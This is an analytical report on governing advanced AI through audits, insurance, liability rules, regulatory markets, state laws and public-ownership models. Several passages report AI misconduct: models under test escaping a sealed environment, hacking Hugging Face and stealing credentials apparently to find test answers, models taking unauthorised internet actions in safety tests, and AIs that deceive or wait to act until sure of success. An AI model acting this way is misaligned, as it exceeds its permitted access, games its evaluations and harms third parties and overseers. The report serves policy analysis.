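Auditors sell an outside check of a developer's systems or procedures against a standard. A developer that passes gains a certificate to show customers, and one without a certificate loses business. For example, the video-calling company Zoom was criticized for weak encryption when millions of people began using it during the Covid-19 pandemic. It hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its software, and it introduced end-to-end encryption. Customers' distrust clearly mattered, but so did government pressure. In November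 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Zoom of misleading users about its encryption, and the resulting settlement required an independent security assessment every two years.

An auditor also has a reason to please the company that pays it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, has compared private verifiers of AI to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers could shop around for a generous rating. Allen (2026) answers in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that a public licence and a ban on owning shares in the audited company would prevent much of this. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, funded Allen's work. His answer may still be right, but it relies on a government to license the auditors and enforce the ban.

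In procurement, the customer checks that suppliers meet its requirements. The US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, bars suppliers that fail its cybersecurity requirements from competing for contracts. Walmart and Apple similarly impose conditions on their suppliers. Tomei and colleagues' case study is the Apollo programme, in which NASA's demands for reliability pushed contractors to improve computers, materials and navigation systems that later had civilian uses.

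Apollo shows how much a demanding buyer can achieve, but that buyer was a government agency with its own engineers and a mission from the president. Even with its standards, three astronauts died in a launch pad fire in 1967. Few buyers of AI have comparable power. According to Allen, large companies routinely accept terms from the leading AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they have so few developers to choose from.

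Due diligence is investors' investigation of a company before they invest. Developers that look well run get capital on better terms. Tomei and colleagues express the investor's judgement as a risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is the spread of possible returns and *λ* is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. For an investor with a *λ* of 0.2, an investment with an expected return of $20 million and a spread of $50 million is worth $10 million. A safety programme that halved the spread would raise that to $15 million.

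The paper acknowledges that the formula covers private returns but leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. A developer could therefore score well while endangering the public.

Tomei and colleagues use BP as their case study for due diligence. BP's Deepwater Horizon rig spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The company lost $105 billion in stock-market value and paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more about its risks and to put $5 billion a year into moving towards renewable energy.

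BP is a weak example of prevention, because the investors acted after the disaster. Courts and public agencies, rather than shareholders, imposed much of the $65 billion cost. The move to renewables did not last. In February 2025, a month after the paper came out, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year, under pressure from an activist investor who wanted higher returns.

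All four mechanisms need information that developers now keep mostly private. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures, such as how much computing a developer uses each quarter for safety work compared with training. They expect that without common measures, companies will engage in "safety washing", advertising precautions that do little.

### A company that cannot pay for the harm

Even a fully informed market may not be enough when an accident would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm (probability times size) from $10 billion to $5 billion. This would save society more than the safeguard costs, so the developer ought to buy it.

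The company's shareholders, however, can lose no more than their investment, so the disaster would cost them at most $100 billion. The safeguard would cost them $2 billion and reduce their expected loss only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so they decline it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court would order. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter such a company.

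More generally, let the safeguard cost *c* and lower the probability of disaster by Δ*p*. If the harm is *L* and the company can pay at most *W*, a company that cares only about money will buy the safeguard when Δ*p* × min(*L*, *W*) is greater than *c*. In this example Δ*p* is 0.005, so the company would buy the safeguard only if it were worth more than $400 billion.

The leading developers have passed that mark. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its public offering, so on paper its shareholders have enough to lose. But that value mostly reflects expected future profits, many of which a trillion-dollar accident would wipe out. Before the offering, the company held $131 billion in cash and investments.

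Some harms would also exceed any company's value. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI accident that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation has valued a life at roughly $13 million when weighing safety rules. At that figure, the harm would be roughly $13 trillion, almost nine times Anthropic's value.

Compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected payout, the premium would be $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. The developer would then spend $2 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work, because its own money would be at stake.

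The amount of insurance the law required would matter a great deal. The table assumes that the insurer pays first and the developer pays the rest until its assets run out.

| Arrangement | Harm that enters the developer's sum | What the $2 billion safeguard saves it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $300 million of cover | $100.3 billion | $0.5015 billion |
| $100 billion of cover | $200 billion | $1 billion |
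| $300 billion of cover | $400 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion of cover | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion of cover from an insurer with only $20 billion | $120 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $1 trillion of cover at the same premium for everyone | None | Nothing |

The developer breaks even with $300 billion of cover, but all the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure other insurers) had only about $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. An insurer that promises more than it has is itself judgment-proof. If it has only $20 billion, it would lose at most that much in the disaster, so it might charge only $200 million for a trillion-dollar policy and cut the price by only $100 million for the safeguard.

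Insurance is worse than no insurance if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works. The insurer then has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium, so the developer saves nothing by being careful. Insurance also removes the $0.5 billion incentive the developer had to be careful before it was insured. People take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard.

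Insurance also fails when a harm would lead to no claims, because insurers then have no reason to charge for the risk. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to make a claim. AI could also harm many people too slightly for any of them to sue, or leave victims unable to prove which model contributed.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's inspections and discounts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He thinks insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. Customers who are injured can stop buying, which gives a company a reason to protect them that it lacks for strangers. He also expects a young industry to be overconfident about rare disasters, and he expects developers racing for market share to spend too little on safety research, partly because competitors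 can copy the results.

Trout doubts that insurers will realise this potential by themselves. His preferred law would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. The law would also bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. A captive pays claims with the developer's own money, so the developer has no more to lose than it would without insurance.

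A mutual insurer owned by today's largest developers could have members worth several trillion dollars, which makes $300 billion of cover more plausible than it first looks. But it would have to collect much of the money after an accident, when its members' share prices would probably have collapsed together. Members would also have to show their most secret work to an insurer partly owned by their rivals. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the study.

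An earlier paper of his, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain critical accidents, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap set well above what it could pay from its own assets, and it would have to carry insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the developer can again leave harm beyond it out of its calculations. Making only the developer liable reduces litigation but weakens the incentives for companies that use the models to prevent accidents.

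### Charging for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, some writers want courts to charge for them in advance. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*, where "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson expects that for each such catastrophe there would be many smaller incidents in which an AI tries something similar and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for these incidents, and more for those that came closer to catastrophe, he argues, they would also work hard to prevent the catastrophe itself. He favours strict liability, which courts already apply to dynamite and pet tigers, because it is hard to say how much care would be enough.

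His formula for the damages is *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ, where *H* is the actual harm, *M* is a minimum amount, *F* is a multiplier greater than one and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven of the signs describe the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

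An incident in July 2026 shows how this might work. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with their safeguards switched off, in a sealed environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. They stole credentials and moved through its systems for most of four days, but touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. According to Allen, OpenAI had not agreed by September.

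If a court valued the harm at $5 million, the law set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, and four of the signs applied, OpenAI would owe $6 million × 81, or $486 million. With six signs, it would owe almost $4.4 billion. The formula makes a minor break-in expensive enough for a board to notice. But the bill triples each time a judge accepts another sign, and several of the signs, such as deception by an AI, would be very hard to prove in court.

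Weil makes a similar proposal using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, courts would add them when an AI causes harm that the company can afford to compensate, but that could easily have been too large for it to afford. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

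The example of the $100 billion developer shows how large the awards would have to be. A trillion-dollar disaster would leave $900 billion unpaid, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $9 billion. If a related near miss has a 20% chance of happening, punitive damages of $45 billion would make the developer pay that $9 billion on average. If the safeguard halves both chances, it saves the developer an expected $4.5 billion in punitive damages and $0.5 billion from the disaster. The total of $5 billion equals what the safeguard saves society.

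If the near miss has only a 5% chance, the award has to be $180 billion, which the developer can't pay. The method therefore works in this example only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the disaster. Some dangers may give plenty of warning. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. But an AI that waited until it was sure of success might give no warning, and many safety researchers worry most about this case.

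Near-miss liability could also reward the wrong precautions. A measure that prevented small accidents but didn't reduce the chance of disaster would still save the developer $4.5 billion. Hiding the accidents would save money too. Courts would have to judge how closely each incident was related to the larger danger, and someone would have to make developers report incidents. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

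American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For $5 million of harm, that would usually limit punitive damages to about $45 million, a thousandth of the award in the example.

### What insurers will cover

Most insurers already cover some AI accidents without having decided to. Older policies for professional mistakes or cyberattacks often don't mention AI, so a court might make the insurer pay. The industry calls this silent cover, and because nobody has set a price for the risk, it gives policyholders no reason to be careful. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that silent cover makes up the bulk of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for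 Agentic AI Risks* put the share at more than 90%, and mentioned people in the industry who think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products. Their suspicion is understandable because AIUC led the study, but its co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and established insurers.

Insurers have started to remove the silent cover. More than 60 American insurance groups applied to exclude AI from policies in 2026, most of them using standard wording that became available that January, and state officials approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. The insurer W. R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let a plaintiff remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've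 Lost Cover* (Hinton, November 2026) reported the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally's view that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in.

Meanwhile, a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI is growing. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, backed by firms in the Lloyd's of London market, covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from inaccurate AI output. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. Testudo began insuring companies against lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy that June.

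Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They conclude that insurers are choosing which threats to cover rather than simply withdrawing. Some advertise cover for models that grow less accurate over time, others for copyright claims or fraud using faked videos. This is evidence of what insurers advertise, because the study relied mainly on public materials, not the contracts that decide claims.

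Trout and colleagues find only one truly new problem for insurers: so many companies use the same few models. They put the share of three providers at over 80% of deployments. Insurers normally rely on most policyholders not having an accident in the same year, but a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Insurers also lack useful past prices. The losses Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Old claims would quickly become outdated, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. They suggest basing premiums on tests of what a system does now, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Such tests require access to the system, and in June 2026 the broker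 Gallagher Re complained that insurers couldn't properly assess models that developers released only to selected users.

AIUC has gone furthest in tying insurance to a safety standard. It insures only companies certified under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which involves outside tests every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. In Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist of AIUC described insurance as a third way between government rules and voluntary promises, and predicted a $500 billion market by 2030.

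The history of cyber insurance suggests that an insurance market can grow large without making anyone much safer. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. Allen accepts this history but blames it on a lack of shared incident data and common standards, both of which he thinks AI insurers could still establish in time. Fire insurers did better after they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. But nobody can test a loss of control over advanced AI the way a laboratory can test a sample of wire by burning it.

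### Whether premiums reach the leading developers

So far, the price of insurance seems to have almost no influence on the companies building the most capable models. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Nobody would pay more for a policy than it could pay out, and even a $300 million premium would have been less than 0.3% of the $110 billion investment OpenAI announced four months later. By the table's arithmetic, cover of this size makes a $2 billion safeguard worth an extra $1.5 million to the developer.

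*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement, and that its prospectus warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. The company also reported rising costs for insuring its directors and officers, but those policies mainly protect managers from lawsuits over how they run the company. The $1.5 billion settlement is better evidence that making developers pay can work, because any developer would notice a bill that large. It came from ordinary copyright law, the victims were identifiable, and the company could afford the sum.

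Developers can also pass the cost of accidents on to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic offers similar terms. A company that spent $1 million on a model over the past year and lost $50 million because of it could recover at most $1 million. Developers promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for deaths, discrimination or fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring their own risks through captives, which Trout wants to forbid.

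Insurance probably matters more to businesses that use AI and to smaller developers like ElevenLabs. A hospital that can't insure an AI system may not buy it, and losing enough customers could eventually make a leading developer change its product. The developer would mostly be pushed to fix everyday faults, such as wrong diagnoses, because the hospital has no more reason than the developer to pay for a disaster that mostly harms other people.

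Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data and standards. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens, and government support. Allen would copy the layers of American nuclear insurance. Each developer might first carry about $500 million of cover, the industry would jointly pay the next few tens of billions, and the federal government would pay beyond that. This would compensate victims much better than the present system does, but harm in the government's layer would cost the developer nothing unless the government charged it a premium based on the developer's conduct.

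Someone would have to estimate the losses before deciding how large such a scheme should be. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying the US government's annual collection of data from insurers on their exposure to terrorism. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, however, argued in May 2026 that fears about AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right about chatbots and hiring software, where losses are small enough for insurers to learn from them.

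Proposals to force developers to insure go much further than current legislation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. One reply to Hanson on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. Its author first thought Hanson's idea amounted to a near-total ban on AGI, but came to see liability as a modest improvement on a pause. Even the top of that range would be too little to make the $100 billion developer buy its safeguard.

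From July 2027, Connecticut will let private bodies verify AI systems. This is an early form of the regulatory markets that some advocates of a designed regime favour. Ohio, California and members of Congress have proposed related schemes, but none of the American measures that Allen describes would require a developer to buy insurance. The European Union withdrew its planned directive on AI liability in 2025.

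## The case for a deliberately designed regime

Insurers and auditors can help measure risk, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the public should bear. Supporters of a designed regime think elected governments should make that decision but can't make it well with their current institutions.

### The technical gap and the democratic gap

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman describe two gaps that they think a regime must close at the same time. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a public demand for safe AI into tests that a company can run, because most of that knowledge is inside the AI companies. But no voter authorised the companies to decide which dangers everyone else should accept. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed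 verifiers, so he favours a particular remedy.

Private experts can settle some questions alone. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private scientific society in Philadelphia, drew up safety standards for steamboat boilers, and everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, contrast this with bias in AI systems, where people disagree about the goal itself. If 50 of 100 job applicants from one town are qualified, and 30 of 100 from another, a perfectly accurate hiring program would pick 50 and 30. A program that had to pick equal numbers from each town would misjudge at least 20 people. An engineer can calculate these errors, but choosing between the programs is a political decision. So is deciding how much extra risk of an engineered epidemic to accept in return for faster medical research.

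Governments have mostly left such choices to industry standards bodies. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, a business adopts objectives such as fairness and decides for itself what they mean. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them with anyone.

China's standards body has been much more specific. It requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. So a government can write detailed technical rules when it wants to. But counting refusals is far easier than testing whether a model would deceive its developer, and Hadfield and Clark say the effect of these rules on the systems' quality and cost is still unknown.

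Hadfield and Freedman also appeal to history. American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges through a private association, because every line gained from matching the others. Stockbrokers are a harder case, since a broker can profit by cheating customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the private body that regulates them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

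A few examples chosen by advocates can't prove a general rule, but the distinction makes sense. AI developers would readily agree on a file format, but agreeing to delay their best models is much harder because a company that keeps such a promise loses business to one that breaks it. A government can bind companies that refuse to join, which also protects careful developers from being undercut. Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary promises can even make binding rules less likely by persuading the public that someone is already in charge.

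They cite a Quinnipiac survey in which nearly 70% of over 1,500 American adults said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The survey shows support for regulation in general, and only in one country. An American legislature can give Americans a democratic say in how AI is developed, but it isn't accountable to the other 96% of humanity.

### A market in regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which private organisations regulate the AI companies and governments regulate those organisations. They first published the idea in 2019. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the private organisations would regulate. Their most detailed example concerns the danger that a model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

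1. The government sets the outcome. In this case, there must be high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain dangerous agents.
2. The government licenses several private regulators. A group of experts examines each applicant's methods, and asks for more as the science improves.
3. By a fixed date, every developer of an advanced model must hire one of these regulators. The regulator chooses the tests, tells the developer what to fix and can impose fines.
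4. The government audits the regulators. It can suspend or revoke the licence of any whose methods fail to deliver the outcome.

The regulatory market is meant to attract money and talent. Engineers who now build AI could start venture-backed companies that test it, and earn far more than a government would pay. Developers could choose the cheapest or least disruptive regulator, but the licence would set the level of safety that every regulator had to deliver. FINRA, by contrast, has a monopoly, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes the complaint that FINRA has become something like a government agency.

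A regulatory market could also work across borders without a treaty. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, one country licenses seven regulators and another licenses six of the same seven. A developer that hires one of the six can sell in both countries, and neither government has to accept the other's rules.

The main danger is that regulators will compete to be lenient, since the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Hadfield and Clark's safeguard is to have the government license the regulators. A lenient regulator may win customers, but it will lose its licence, and with it all its customers, if the government finds out.

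How well this works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient regulator. Suppose a regulator makes $20 million a year and expects to keep its licence for ten more years, so losing the licence would cost it $200 million. If leniency would bring in an extra $10 million a year, the regulator has a financial reason to stay strict only if the government has more than a 5% chance of catching it each year. Lax regulation of self-driving cars should be easy to catch, because it soon shows up in the accident figures. But if only a catastrophe would expose the regulator, and the chance of one is 1% a year, leniency would bring in an extra $10 million a year at an expected cost of $2 million.

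For rare disasters, the government has to test the regulators' methods instead of waiting for results. It could give a regulator a model that government scientists know to be dangerous and see whether the regulator notices. Such a test requires some of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that recruiting experts would become easier but remain difficult.

The small number of leading developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark say that competing regulators would struggle to survive if they had only two or three companies to regulate. The United States has about five leading developers, so if each regulator needed at least two of them as customers, there would be room for only two regulators, and revoking one's licence would leave the other with a monopoly. Smaller and foreign developers would make room for more regulators, but no regulator would want to lose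 one of the five leading developers.

Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases in which private checks failed for lack of public supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors repeatedly reported that the aviation authority's oversight was inadequate. A regulatory market might make supervision easier, because officials would watch five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. That advantage disappears for the most advanced models, which have about as many developers as there would be regulators. Hadfield and Clark also say the scheme can't make up for a government unwilling to regulate.

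Hadfield separately proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested each model, and businesses would face penalties for buying access to an unregistered one. Officials could quickly halt sales of a model by suspending its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether the register should cover models that a business uses only internally. This matters because a developer may use its most capable system in its own laboratory long before it sells access.

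### What American states have enacted

No American state seems to have created a full regulatory market. California took a step towards one on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how "independent verification organizations" can qualify and lose that status. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and a verifier may take money from the developer it assesses as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

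The legal protection developers would get for hiring a verifier shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version gave developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model. A later draft, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), only required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This helps victims if a verifier has been too lenient, but it gives developers less reason to seek verification.

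Starting in January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out certain AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade association opposed both bills. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major developers of advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut's scheme, by contrast, is a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, and developers that pass can use the result as evidence in court. Fathom also reported that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea.

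Ohio's HB 628 would license verifiers and create an advisory council in the attorney general's office, as Maisva explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill would also give verified developers the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. It was still in committee in mid-2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 628*.

Illinois requires AI developers to buy an audit, and California will decide who is competent to sell one. A regulatory market needs both rules in the same jurisdiction, along with a public target that officials can use to judge the results.

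### Three models of public ownership

A regulatory market leaves AI companies privately owned, while more ambitious designs would have governments own the leading project. Each design has a historical model, and the models differ sharply in who gets a vote.

The president had the final say over the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and an army general, Leslie Groves, ran it. The project had no shareholders and held no votes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants something similar for AI. Under his plan, as Winter and Bullock summarize it in *Radical Optionality*, the US government would eventually forbid private companies to work on transformative AI and fund its own project. He hopes this would bring much tighter security and a clear chain of command.

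Bostrom's objections about public cost and resistance from the industry's current owners fully apply to a national project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, and Anthropic raised more than three times that in its public offering. The government would also have to compensate the owners of any company it took over.

The objection that a government programme would be too slow is weaker, since the US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945. The programme's security record is mixed, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

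Foreign partners had little protection. In 1943 the United States and Britain secretly agreed that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Three years later Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. This case lends some support to Bostrom's preference for property rights, since a British shareholder could at least have gone to court.

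CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote on its council, so Germany, which contributes about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Estonia. Most decisions need a simple majority. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN might include only Western allies or the whole world.

Bostrom's main worry about a "CERN for AI" is espionage, since the staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. CERN's physicists publish their results anyway, but a stolen AI model could be dangerous if its developers had not yet made it safe. Limiting membership to allies would reduce this problem but would exclude China. Private laboratories also recruit from all over the world, so a joint project might add less risk of espionage than it seems.

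Bostrom also doubts that a joint laboratory modelled on CERN could be set up quickly or keep pace with private companies. Funding would be a serious difficulty, because CERN spends less than $2 billion a year and Anthropic's public offering raised about sixty times that. Bostrom grants that a joint laboratory could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers. However, the United States and China seem unlikely to accept having the same vote as Estonia.

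Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, solved that problem by weighting votes. Member countries were shareholders, and their voting power roughly followed their investment and use of the system. A separate chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The American member began with about 61% of the votes. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%.

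Intelsat's history partly answers the complaint that treaties take too long. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, within a year of its founding, because its members started under temporary rules and argued about the permanent ones later. They could do this because the United States dominated at first. Forethought's plan for an international AI project, which would give the United States 52% of the equity, also relies on one country being willing to lead.

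Bostrom sees Intelsat as the closest of the three to his own model, since its members expected a financial return. But in his view an AI version would lack private owners with the influence to protect it from its host government. He also thinks AI companies would rather run their own projects than do contract work for a consortium. Intelsat eventually became a private company.

He concedes that some countries might find a partnership of governments more legitimate than a foreign corporation. These countries might also keep more of the profits. If the United States taxed an American AI company at 21%, a foreign government with a tenth of the shares would have a claim on $7.90 of every $100 in pre-tax profit, compared with $10 in an untaxed consortium.

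None of these projects would by itself stop anyone else from building the same technology. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by creating their own satellite system, Intersputnik. Bostrom argues that if governments became willing to close their own AI projects in favour of a joint one, they might be equally willing to defer to an American company whose shares they could buy, though he admits they might not. A Chinese leader could defend a joint laboratory to people at home as a partnership between equals, but it would be difficult to describe shares in a company under American law that way.

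### Preparing while governments are slow

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars who work on AI, want governments to prepare for transformative AI without yet choosing a final design. They accept that developers have good reasons to avoid a disaster, which would ruin their reputations and bring strict regulation. But competition encourages developers to spend too little on safety, and the gravest risks, such as threats to national security or democratic stability, are externalities.

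Some advocates of a deliberately designed regime oppose imposing strict rules immediately, because nobody yet knows which rules to write and developers might move to more permissive countries. They would instead spend public money on the ability to regulate. They want developers to report on their most advanced models, employees to be able to warn officials without losing their jobs, and governments to test models before release. They also want officials to be able to update legal definitions without a new statute.

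The argument is that institutions take time to build. If an agency needs three years to recruit and train its staff, and a danger becomes obvious only a year before it does serious damage, a government that waits for proof will have its agency ready two years after the damage. That seems a good reason to start early, even for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely. Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they say the burden on companies would be negligible, since compulsory testing could delay a valuable product for weeks.

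New powers can also be revoked before anyone needs them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Hadfield recounts.

The research organisation RAND has studied what groups outside government can do in the meantime. For *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises. They conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time.

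Developers and cloud providers could set up separate risk departments, give staff a formal way to raise concerns, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A smaller business could name a responsible executive, list its uses of AI and make sure a person can override the important ones. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward careful developers. Employers, unions and charities could retrain workers and help communities prepare for shocks, which insurers and safety regulators wouldn't normally do.

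Interviews and exercises are a reasonable way to find steps organisations could take, but they don't show how much those steps would reduce the danger. The steps are also voluntary. Of the organisations on this list, cloud providers have the most power, because a developer can't train a large model without computers. But a provider that turned away a reckless customer would lose the revenue to a competitor, and several providers own large stakes in the developers they would have to refuse.

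### How the designs compare

The table rates each design on the six functions of governance, assuming it works roughly as its supporters intend. The ratings for the three public projects exclude any benefit from a treaty against rival projects, because governments would have to negotiate that separately.

| Function | Regulatory market | National project | Joint laboratory | Shareholding consortium | Winter and Bullock's preparation |
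|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Strong | Strong | Partial: members must agree | Partial: large members dominate | Weak: leaves most aims for later |
| Covering all relevant actors | Partial: companies selling in the country | Partial: home country only, if private work is banned | Weak | Weak | Partial: domestic developers |
| Gathering information | Strong | Strong inside the project | Strong inside the project | Strong inside the project | Strong |
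| Stopping dangerous work | Partial: internal use may escape | Strong inside the project | Partial: needs a majority | Partial: needs enough weighted votes | Weak until governments add powers |
| Enforcing decisions | Partial: depends on audits | Strong at home | Weak outside the project | Weak outside the project | Weak until governments add powers |
| Answering to those affected | Partial: through national governments | Weak if secret | Partial: equal votes for members | Partial: votes follow money | Partial: through national governments |

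The regulatory market does well partly because the six functions describe what regulators do. It could also fail without anyone noticing. If the audits were poor, developers would still hold certificates from licensed regulators, and the public would reasonably assume that somebody competent had checked.

The joint laboratory and the consortium are weakest on coverage, because neither can control projects outside it. A treaty against rival projects would help if countries obeyed it, but the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Inspectors might find a huge data centre more easily than a germ laboratory, but as AI training becomes more efficient, a cheating government would have less equipment to hide.

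A national project has a different weakness. The officials responsible for stopping dangerous work are also under orders to get it done. The United States tried this arrangement with the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories after the war and, from 1954, both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that promotion came first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator.

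## Do shareholders have a say in what AI companies do?

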